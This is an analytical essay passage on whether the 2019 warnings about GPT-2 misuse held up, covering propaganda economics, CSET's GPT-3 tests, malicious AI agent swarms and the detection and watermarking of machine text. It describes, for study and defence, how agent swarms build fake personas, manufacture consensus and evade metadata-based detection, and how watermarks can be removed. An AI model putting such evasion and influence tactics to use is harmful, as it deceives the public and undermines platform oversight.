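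The best reply is that much of what OpenAI feared in 2019 does not depend on demand. People don't seek out abusive replies, and the officials who received fake comments on net neutrality were not looking for misinformation. Most of the studies also count visits to websites listed as untrustworthy, so their figures would not include a bot's comment under an honest news report. The argument from demand therefore answers the fear of mass-produced fake news much better than it answers the fears of spam, harassment and faked public support.

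Serious harm can also occur when average exposure is low. Budak and colleagues themselves thought the danger was greatest among the few people who see a great deal of false and extreme material, and they cited worrying evidence linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. If machine-written text gave those people more of this material to read, or drew a few more people into the group, the figures for the typical user would barely change.

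Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and Western Europe, and from before good text generators were widely available. Budak and colleagues expected people elsewhere to see more false content, partly because platforms did less to police it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and dealing with misleading content went to countries outside the United States. Evidence from these other countries may be hard to get. The commentary *Misinformed about misinformation* describes platforms shutting down projects that share data with researchers, particularly in the Global South.

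Researchers have not settled the matter even for rich countries. J.M. Berger (2024), who studies extremism, objected that the Nature paper refuted only three very specific claims. Scientific American reported on a rival commentary in the same journal that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. The argument from demand can be tested, though. It is wrong if ordinary users see a growing share of false material as text gets cheaper to produce, and nothing else has made them want more of it.

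### Better and more personal falsehoods

Simon and colleagues argued that people who spread falsehoods could already make them more convincing and often did not bother. Photoshop has existed for decades, but fact-checkers still struggle more with crude tricks, such as real pictures taken out of context. Readers who want to believe a story do not need it to be polished, and a polished fake may even do worse than a rough one, because the rough one can look more authentic.

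They also pointed out that generative AI can help honest journalists. Because false content is so rare, they calculated, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before the overall effect was bad. That range corresponds to false content making up between 1% and 5% of what people read. But the calculation treats the harm from one more false story as equal to the benefit from one more true story. A false story that leads someone to refuse medical treatment can do far more harm than that.

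Simon and Altay, two of the three authors, later gave up part of this point. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they assumed that cheaper high-quality text would help producers of misinformation more than reliable publishers, because news organisations have reputations to protect and fabricators have little to lose. They kept their overall conclusion and thought the elections of 2023 and 2024 had supported it. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that generative AI had not caused the widespread catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but warned against mistaking this for "stability".

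Simon and Altay now relied mainly on the claim that who shares something matters more than how good it looks. A blurry phone video has more effect if the BBC shares it than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. This is persuasive about news, but less so about impersonation, where the attacker borrows somebody else's credibility and good writing helps. The claim would also be weaker if the same unknown accounts, telling the same stories to the same audience, gained many more readers by switching to better-written text. Zellers and colleagues found that readers trusted Grover's rewritten propaganda slightly more, but this does not show that it would reach more readers, since they measured trust and not spread.

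Simon and colleagues argued in 2023 that a propagandist's main expense is reaching people, which a text generator does not make cheaper. A language model also has no direct information about its reader to use in personalising text. Studies of political advertisements tailored to people's personalities had found small effects at best.

The view that the fear was exaggerated is more convincing for political advertising than for fraud. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and a target's public posts may contain all the information a fraudster needs, as they did for ZeroFox's program. Language models also reduce the labour of tailoring each message.

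In a footnote, Simon and colleagues had also set aside as entirely speculative the idea that chatbots might pose as people, form relationships with large numbers of users and then start feeding them misinformation. By 2025, Simon and Altay counted relationships between people and AI among the main arguments they had to answer. They accepted growing evidence that a conversation with a language model can change people's opinions on subjects from vaccines to conspiracy theories. But the researchers had paid their participants, and Simon and Altay thought it was still cheaper to reach voters with ordinary campaign messages. Their case would be much weaker if covert chatbots could hold the attention of unpaid people and change their minds more cheaply than advertising.

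## The view that the fear was early, not mistaken

Some researchers who study propaganda think OpenAI described a real danger in 2019 but was wrong to attribute it to GPT-2. They think the model did little visible harm because it was unreliable and awkward to use, problems that later models would not have.

Solaiman and colleagues had pointed towards this in November 2019, when they warned about a simple public service for producing text in bulk. They compared it to two other easy-to-use tools, the DeepFakes app and LOIC, a program that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

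OpenAI opened access to its models gradually. It announced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020 but kept it on its own servers and required early applicants to explain what they wanted it for. It dropped the waiting list about eighteen months later. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) still listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools as a critical unknown.

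Misuse became visible soon afterwards. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, described networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had checked the output. Musser also noted that deepfakes stayed a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and that fake images became common only once simple image generators appeared. This evidence suggests that propagandists respond more to ease of use than to raw ability, which fits the 2019 forecast well.

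### What GPT-3 could do for a propagandist

In May 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the first broad test of a language model on a propagandist's actual tasks. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* divides the work into six tasks:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
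|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the manner of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
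| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups | Credible within minutes, with human help; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages to change people's views on foreign policy | Some survey respondents changed position |

The persuasion test involved 1,171 Americans, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After respondents saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. This was much better evidence for the last step of the 2019 argument than anything available in 2019. But the survey showed every respondent all five messages, while a propagandist would have to find a way to get people to see them.

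GPT-3 did best when a skilled person wrote its instructions and edited the results, an arrangement CSET called a human-machine team. Its stories often wandered and it tended towards extreme views, but neither fault matters much in disinformation. Even so, the researchers wrote that no existing system could replace "the entirety of the IRA" (the Internet Research Agency), according to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). They expected the model to help staff like the agency's produce far more and try many versions of a message.

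CSET considered its results a low estimate, since real propagandists would have more resources and fewer scruples. It still described a future of automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable. It advised defenders to target fake accounts and the other infrastructure that spreads messages, because GPT-3's text was too hard to tell from human writing. Sceptics could find some support in this advice, because if accounts are the best place to stop a campaign, good text alone is of limited use to a propagandist.

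### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues, from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, consulted 30 experts at a workshop in October 2021. They organised their forecast around a scheme by Camille François that disinformation researchers already used, which covers who runs an operation, how they behave, and what content they put out.

They expected cheaper text to bring in more actors and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. One of their examples dates from October 2019, when Idaho asked for public comments on changes to Medicaid, its health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 as an experiment, and volunteers later could not tell them from people's comments. Zelikman had warned about almost exactly this abuse, and a single student carried it out eight months after OpenAI's announcement.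 The fear of fake public comments was therefore hardly even early, though this case was an experiment rather than a real campaign.

As for behaviour, some existing tactics would become cheaper, such as trying a message on one platform before spreading it to others. New tactics would also become possible. A website could write a separate article for every combination of a reader's age, sex and politics, or a chatbot could argue with people one at a time. Goldstein and colleagues did not know whether tailoring would be worth the trouble, but they had evidence that machine-written text could get a response from busy people. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,132 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others.

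The argument about content is the most concrete, because it explains how past operations were caught. Operators short of writers copy and paste, and investigators search for the repeated text. Russian military intelligence ran a site called the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists. When articles under their names were copied from one another, an editor elsewhere noticed and started asking questions. Later Russian operators hired real freelancers, who looked into their employer and exposed it. With a language model, neither group would have needed to risk copying text or hiring freelancers.

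Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but called their task "inherently speculative". Most of their predictions are about what operators could do, and they did not estimate how much more the public would see or believe.

### What a post costs

The economic argument needs only two formulas. If people write everything, one post costs

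w / L

where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. If a model writes drafts and a person picks the good ones, a usable post costs

(w / R + c) / p

where R is the number of drafts a person can review in an hour, c is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Computing costs so little that it hardly matters, so using the model saves money whenever R / L is greater than 1 / p. If one draft in five is usable, for example, a reviewer must get through more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

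Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer earns $10 an hour and writes five posts an hour, so each post costs $2. A reviewer on the same wage checks 60 machine-written drafts an hour and keeps half, so each usable post costs 33 cents in wages. Computing costs half a cent per draft, or one cent per usable post, which brings the total to 34 cents, about 83% less than the writer's $2.

But the operator also has to open accounts, keep them from being banned and get people to see the posts. The model doesn't reduce any of these costs in this example, so they shrink the saving:

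| Accounts and reach, per post | Total, written by people | Total, written by a model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $0.34 | 83% |
| $1 | $3.00 | $1.34 | 55% |
| $5 | $7.00 | $5.34 | 24% |
| $20 | $22.00 | $20.34 | 8% |

People who think the fear was early and people who think it was exaggerated disagree in large part about which row is realistic. Simon and colleagues, who hold that reaching people is a propagandist's main expense, would choose one near the bottom.

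Musser used real figures where any existed. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of $0.44 a post. Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists could review posts than write them, so Musser assumed 2 to 10 times, based on studies of programmers. (The invented reviewer above is 12 times as fast as the writer, which is more favorable to the machine than anything in Musser's range.) Musser then calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of these numbers.

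On average, a model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. If three-quarters were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. Estimates of that saving range very widely, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Ten million posts is close to the number of tweets that the Senate Intelligence Committee attributed to the Internet Research Agency, and $3 million would have paid the agency's running costs for less than two and a half months. So the saving is real but would not have transformed the agency's budget. Musser leaves accounts and distribution out of the model, and acknowledges that for some operations these may cost more than content. The model also leaves out improvements in quality, such as better English, which might matter more to a foreign propagandist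 than the savings.

Musser's results on access bear directly on OpenAI's decision in 2019. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. If a propagandist's only alternative were paying writers, the developer would have to detect about 4% of the propagandist's outputs to make a fairly good model not worth using. But if a slightly worse model is free to download, the propagandist switches to it, and monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

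Musser also found that training a model from scratch for propaganda would almost never pay. It made financial sense only above roughly 410 million posts, compared with fine-tuning a free model for $600. Howard and Zelikman had both assumed in 2019 that a determined government would build its own model. If Musser is right, most governments would wait for someone else to publish one, so decisions about publishing models matter more than the critics of staged release thought, although a single cautious laboratory still achieves little if others publish.

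### AI swarms

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they come in, need minimal human oversight and can work across several platforms.

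Suppose an operator wants people to distrust a country's election commission. The swarm first creates accounts, each with its own history, tone, interests and record of its past conversations. An account posing as a nurse who posts about her shifts and another posing as a retired football coach can spend months in online groups before either mentions the election. By then they have relationships to draw on, which ordinary bots lack because they only repeat a script.

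The agents map who talks to whom and look for communities likely to be receptive. They mostly act independently and periodically check in with a central program, which updates the campaign's message. They don't need to post the same words at the same time, the pattern that older detection methods rely on.

Next, the agents test many versions of a claim, measure which ones draw the most replies and shares, and spread those. A human team can do this too, but only with a few versions at a time. Schroeder and colleagues suggested that a swarm might run millions of such tests.

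The end result is manufactured consensus. The nurse, the coach and a thousand others express the same doubt in different groups, like each other's posts and appear never to have met. People decide what to believe partly from what others seem to believe, often more than from evidence. The average of many people's judgements can be more accurate than an expert's, but only if the people judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator represent one opinion, and a reader who takes them for a thousand opinions will be far too confident. The posts need not contain any false statements except about who is writing them. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, contrasted this manufactured consensus with the "megaphone" of earlier bots.

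Much of this had already been said in 2019. The "machine personas" that Adkins and Hibbard described also posed as ordinary users and made doubters feel outnumbered, and Lowe had argued that automated campaigns would work because people follow apparent majorities. Schroeder and colleagues also described swarms that harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life. This is the automated abuse OpenAI feared, carried out with better technology. The main new elements in their account were memory, testing and planning, none of which GPT-2 had.

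### Simulations and real platforms

Researchers have demonstrated the parts of a swarm separately. They have built groups of agents that remember, plan and develop shared habits, and conversations with language models have shifted some people's beliefs in experiments. A whole campaign is much harder to study, partly because releasing one on the public would be unethical.

In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) instead built a simulated social platform and ran influence campaigns on it with up to 100,000 agents. The software records what each agent was trying to do, what it posted, who saw the post and how the simulated population's beliefs changed afterward. The work shows that such a campaign can run at scale and that researchers can trace it from start to finish, but not how far it would persuade real people, because the simulated beliefs change according to rules the experimenter sets. Schroeder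 and colleagues recommended simulation mainly for testing detectors, since defenders have no access to the inner workings of an attacker's swarm.

The first reports from real platforms came in September 2026. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for the New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had set hundreds of agents to open fake accounts and coordinate posts with minimal human involvement. They described the campaigns as crude. The reports establish that agents can handle every stage of an operation, which nobody had shown in 2019, but not that agents can win a community's trust over months.

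A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They proposed four levels of automation: people using AI to write posts, people directing a set of distinct fake personas, agents that adapt a campaign with reduced supervision, and agents that also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. They treated the fourth level as speculative and expected teams of people and models to come first, with people providing local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement, and the model providing volume and translation. CSET had reached much the same conclusion about GPT-3 five years earlier.

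Their paper is about Africa, where the limits on a swarm are especially clear. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, and radio was still the most widely used source of news across the 38 countries in one survey. Language models are also weaker in many African languages. But the people who are online include the journalists, politicians and religious leaders whose views reach everyone else through radio and conversation. An operator could get around the language problem by hiring a local person, and the models' weakness in these languages also makes automated moderation worse.

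### Mistrust as the harm

Some people worry less that machine-written text will persuade readers than that it will make them stop believing anyone. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warned that audiences may stop believing any source, and that some adversaries consider this a goal in itself. Schroeder and colleagues called this condition "epistemic vertigo". An operator may even welcome exposure, because news of a large fake network makes people suspect genuine accounts too. People can then dismiss anyone with an inconvenient opinion as a bot.

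They expected people to respond by retreating into private groups or relying on crude signs of authenticity, such as fame, follower counts and verification badges. They also expected ordinary people to lose their audiences while celebrities and politicians kept theirs. In 2019 OpenAI had hoped the public would become a little more skeptical of what it read, but on this argument that skepticism is part of the harm.

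This harm does not require anyone to believe a false story, so the finding that few people read false news does not rule it out. It is also hard to test, because a campaign counts as a success whether it persuades people or they see through it and become more suspicious. To support the argument, researchers would need to show that people exposed to machine-written posts, or to news about them, come to trust accurate sources less. Warnings about swarms might have the same effect. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged that the outcome could be better than they feared, because suspicious readers may turn to professional journalism, and because platforms lose money if users leave.

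### What sceptics can answer

Both sides cite the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign of 2016, which mostly reached a few heavy users. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this is partly because the agency relied on human staff, who were expensive, slow and unable to revise their approach often. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

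A sceptic would say that the agency had plenty of posts and too few readers. Agents that write better and revise faster would still compete for the same limited attention, and they would post from accounts that nobody has a reason to follow. The strongest answer is that a swarm would join existing communities instead of waiting for followers, which is plausible but so far untested outside simulations. This answer would be much better supported if adaptive agents on a real platform reached ordinary users much more often than the same number of human-run fake accounts.

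DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, takes a position between the two camps. DiResta, who helped write the 2023 framework, thinks generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

Timing is also a problem, because defenders of a forecast without a date can always say it was early. Clark did give a date, one or two years from 2019, which was about right for the writing itself. By 2021 GPT-3 could do most of what OpenAI had described, but agents did not run campaigns by themselves until 2026.

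## Whether readers and software can recognise machine text

People who raised the alarm in 2019 assumed that readers could not tell machine-written text from a person's and that platforms could not filter it out. Seven years later, most readers still can't tell. Detection software was unreliable for much of that time, but by late 2026 the best programs could recognise long machine-written texts with very few false alarms. Social media posts are much shorter, though, and platforms mostly find fake accounts by other means.

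### Readers in 2019

Kreps and McCain extended their experiment with the New York Times story about a North Korean ship to the larger versions of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues reported that they again hand-picked the most readable continuations. Readers found the articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Articles from the two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles, and one of them scored higher than the real article.

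Choosing the best articles makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain dropped this step in a second study. Three versions of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of the same article, and a script removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Readers were far from fully convinced even by the full model, whose score works out at just under 3 out of 4 per question.

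Many readers wrote that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected "fake news". One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But nobody suggested that a machine had written the story. This shows that the text did not make readers think of a machine when they had no other reason to, as is usual for people scrolling through a news feed, though again it was not a direct test. All the stories were also about one event, and the readers were better educated than Americans in general and more likely to be Democrats.

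Zellers and colleagues found that trust rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3 when Grover rewrote propaganda, but that its versions of ordinary news were worse than the human originals.

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked people whether a person or a computer had written a passage. Half the passages came from web pages and half from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Mechanical Turk workers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group were correct more than 70% of the time on the longest passages, which were well under 200 words.

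Results also depended on how GPT-2 chose its words. The researchers compared three methods, and trained software to detect each one:

| How GPT-2 picked each word | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 most probable words | 64% | 88% |
| From the smallest group of words with a combined probability of 96% | 77% | 81% |
| From the whole vocabulary | 71% | 79% |

In 2019, the text that fooled people best was also the easiest for software to catch. If GPT-2 can choose any word, it occasionally picks a very unlikely one, and people notice the odd sentence that results. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely words prevents most such mistakes but makes GPT-2 use common words too often, which people don't notice but software can detect by counting words.

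*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that helps readers recognise machine text. It runs a language model over a text and colours each word by how predictable it was. A word among the model's ten most likely guesses is green, one in the top 100 is yellow, one in the top 1,000 is red, and anything less likely is purple. Human writing contains more red and purple than machine text does. In a test with 35 students, who had 90 seconds per text, the colours raised accuracy at detecting machine text from 54% to 72%.

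Gehrmann and colleagues said this improvement came without prior training, but the students were taking a college course on language processing and had a short tutorial on the colours. When Ippolito and colleagues gave a program the same four categories of words, it was right only 52% to 53% of the time. They thought this was because their human passages came from the same kinds of web pages GPT-2 had trained on, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles.

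### Three kinds of detector

Solaiman and colleagues sorted detectors into three kinds. The simplest is a small program that learns from scratch which words and pairs of words are more common in machine-written text. OpenAI's version was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2, but only 74% on text from the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most probable words at each step, the figures were 97% and 93%.

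A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model without further training. It calculates the probability of the whole text under the model and labels the text machine-written if that probability passes a threshold. This method was right 83% to 85% of the time on text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most probable, which was worse than counting words. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, accuracy dropped to 76%.

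A fine-tuned detector is a language model trained further on labelled examples of human and machine writing. OpenAI built one from RoBERTa, a model designed to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. It recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Zellers and colleagues reached 92% by fine-tuning Grover to detect its own articles.

Each of these figures depends on the defender having many examples from the right model. Grover needed 5,000 to reach 92% accuracy. With only a few, its accuracy was around 50%, although adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised it to about 78%. Accuracy also depended on the detector's size. A detector built from the middle-sized Grover was 79.5% accurate on articles from the largest one, while a detector built from the largest was 98.7% accurate on the middle-sized one's articles. Detectors could also fail badly if the writer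 used a different method of choosing words, and Grover missed much of GPT-2's output after GPT-2 was fine-tuned on extremist texts.

Short social media posts were also harder to filter. OpenAI tested its RoBERTa detector on passages of roughly 350 words. Its accuracy passed 90% only when passages reached about 70 words, and many posts are shorter than that.

These results bear on the argument that defenders needed the full GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues thought the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, but OpenAI found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. Defenders apparently needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published a large collection of samples in May. But defenders preparing for fine-tuned versions still needed the model to generate examples.

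### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both machine-written and human posts. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 5% of the 9,900 human posts, which is 495. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged posts are machine-written, so a moderator who deleted them all would mostly be deleting posts written by people.

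This is the base-rate problem. The proportion of flags that are correct is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of posts that are machine-written (the base rate), t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human posts it wrongly flags. Laboratory tests usually have about equal numbers of human and machine texts. With b at 50%, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. When machine-written posts are rare, the result depends mainly on f.

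Universities faced this problem before most social media companies said anything about it. Washington State University ran nearly 150,000 assignments through a detector in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The university estimated that this produced almost 1,500 false flags, assuming the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human work. It cancelled its contract in February 2026. From 2023 to 2025, its hearing boards had cleared the student in one in three AI cases because the detector's score was the only evidence.

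### Withdrawn detectors and false accusations

OpenAI released a new detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, partly to help counter automated misinformation campaigns. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the detector caught 26% of machine-written texts in a deliberately difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, which include most social media posts. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of low accuracy.

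By then, other companies were selling detectors to schools and universities, and some kinds of writers were much more likely than others to be falsely accused. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The experiment is too old to be good evidence about today's detectors, but it does show that a low average error rate can hide a very high one for a particular group. If a filter against influence operations had the same fault, it would silence immigrants and foreigners who were speaking for themselves.

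One false-accusation dispute reached a New York court. Orion Newby, an autistic student at Adelphi University, got a zero for an essay that the detector Turnitin had scored as 100% machine-written. His parents tried two other detectors, and both indicated that a person had written it. In January 2026, the judge annulled the university's finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). The judge relied on an email in which the professor seemed to back away from the accusation, and on unfair procedure, including the university's failure to consider the other two results. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate.

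AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reported in October that American universities were turning away from AI-detection software. Their experience is a reasonable guide to what would happen if platforms removed posts based only on a detector's result, although students get a hearing and the people posting would not.

### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. In one common design, before writing each word, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favours one half. Text without the watermark would draw about half its words from the favoured half. The chance of a 200-word text without the watermark drawing 140 or more words from that half is less than one in 100 million.

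A short post gives much weaker evidence. If 14 of a post's 20 words came from the favoured side, the same proportion, the chance of a human-written post having at least that many would be about one in 17. A platform that removed every post that reached that count would remove nearly 6% of human posts of that length.

Watermarking also depends on the developer's cooperation. A propagandist can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, and leave the watermark out. Rewriting the text with a second model may also remove the watermark. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool for text. One reason it gave was that the tool might stigmatise people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers. Watermarks could help identify careless users of commercial chatbots,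 but they offer little protection against the well-funded groups that OpenAI considered most likely to misuse GPT-2.

### Readers in 2025 and 2026

Most people have not got better at recognising machine text with practice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-introductions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, of poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Training people to recognise GPT-3's writing raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

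Professional experience does little to help readers recognise machine text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. People also often fail to recognise a machine in conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

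People who often use language models for their own writing are an exception. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five such people judged 300 non-fiction articles and, by majority vote, got only one wrong. They looked for words that language models overuse and judged how formal, clear and original the writing was. Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and they were reading whole articles with the question of authorship in mind. But the result shows that people could still tell machine text from human writing, although most readers didn't know what to look for.

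PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes an experiment with real propaganda, in which 880 American adults read articles about the invasion of Ukraine from a Russian propaganda site. Some of the articles dated from before the site began using AI and some from after, and readers found the site about equally credible either way. Editors can also be fooled. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented reporters, and that legitimate outlets had published some of them.

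The 2019 claim about readers has therefore held up well for ordinary people reading typical posts. Editors, moderators and others whose job is to look for machine text could probably do much better with practice.

### Software in 2026

The claim about filtering has held up less well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts. So did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that was simply asked to judge who had written the text. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram labelled none as machine-written and Gemini labelled one (0.01%).

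Language models have only recently become good at recognising machine text. In a smaller sample from the same study, GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged authorship with 55% accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. The improvement closely tracked the models' general abilities. Over these years, their ability to recognise machine writing improved faster than their writing did.

The earlier example of 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, shows how much the lower false-alarm rate matters:

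| Detector | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| OpenAI's detector, 2023 | 26 | 891 | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

One false alarm in 9,687 is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. But even if the true rate were five times higher, about 95% of the flags would still be correct.

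More importantly, these results may not apply to posts, because the documents averaged 751 words and a 20-word post contains far less evidence. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human. Some of those may have been machine-written, but if none were, a third of the flags in the example would be wrong. One of the study's authors works for Pangram, although the strong results for Google's and Anthropic's models do not obviously serve that company's interests. *Beyond Detection* concludes that people can still make machine text nearly undetectable by disguising it.

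Text of mixed authorship is also harder to recognise. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best models detected the machine's part about 80% of the time. It is also unclear how a platform should act on the result, because many honest people use a language model to translate or tidy up what they want to say, and a paid troll can write every word by hand.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether software could name the company behind a text. Two models named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for the other eight developers they were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook text from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for text from Anthropic's Claude. An investigator relying on this method could easily blame the wrong developer.

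The same ability threatens people with good reason to stay anonymous. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, using only the text. This technology may be a greater threat to a dissident with a long public record than to a newly created bot.

### Metadata and AI agents

Platforms relied on evidence outside the text long before detectors were any good. Solaiman and colleagues found that Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all emphasised such evidence when describing their work against malicious accounts. The companies track timing, shared internet addresses and connections between accounts. Academic researchers had also found that time zones, device details and patterns of deleting posts help to spot bots. An account's age is another clue, since an operator who loses many accounts has to keep replacing them with new ones.

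Metadata is more useful to a platform than text. It works on short posts and in any language, and it exposes human trolls as well as programs. It also gives the platform a clearer reason to act, because a person who runs 500 accounts under false names is deceiving people whether or not a machine wrote the posts. Cost may also matter. At Pangram's list price of five cents per 100 words, checking every 100-word post on a site where 1% were machine-written would cost $5 for each machine-written post, though a platform with its own detector would presumably pay much less.

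Text detectors can still help once metadata has grouped suspicious accounts. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute pointed out that a detector which almost never flags human writing can be useful even if it catches only 1% or 2% of a network's output. A detector that catches 2% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text would flag about 20 of a network's 1,000 posts if a machine had written them, and most likely none if people had. A moderator would not need to be sure about any single post. The calculation could mislead if the accounts belonged to real people with a shared style that the detector tended to misjudge, as happened with non-native speakers in 2023.

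AI agents could weaken some of this evidence. An agent can pause as long as a person would before replying and keep plausible working hours. If it spends months building a persona, as in the swarm scenario, its account is no longer new when it joins the campaign. It can also talk mainly to real users, so the fake accounts do not form an obvious cluster. Human operators could already do all this, but it took patience and paid staff.

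Other clues are harder to remove. An operator running hundreds of accounts still has to buy, rent or steal internet addresses, devices and often phone numbers, however capable the software is. Accounts that share a goal must also support the same claims at some point, even if they use different words and post at different times. An operator can make them coordinate less, but then they are less effective at looking like a majority.

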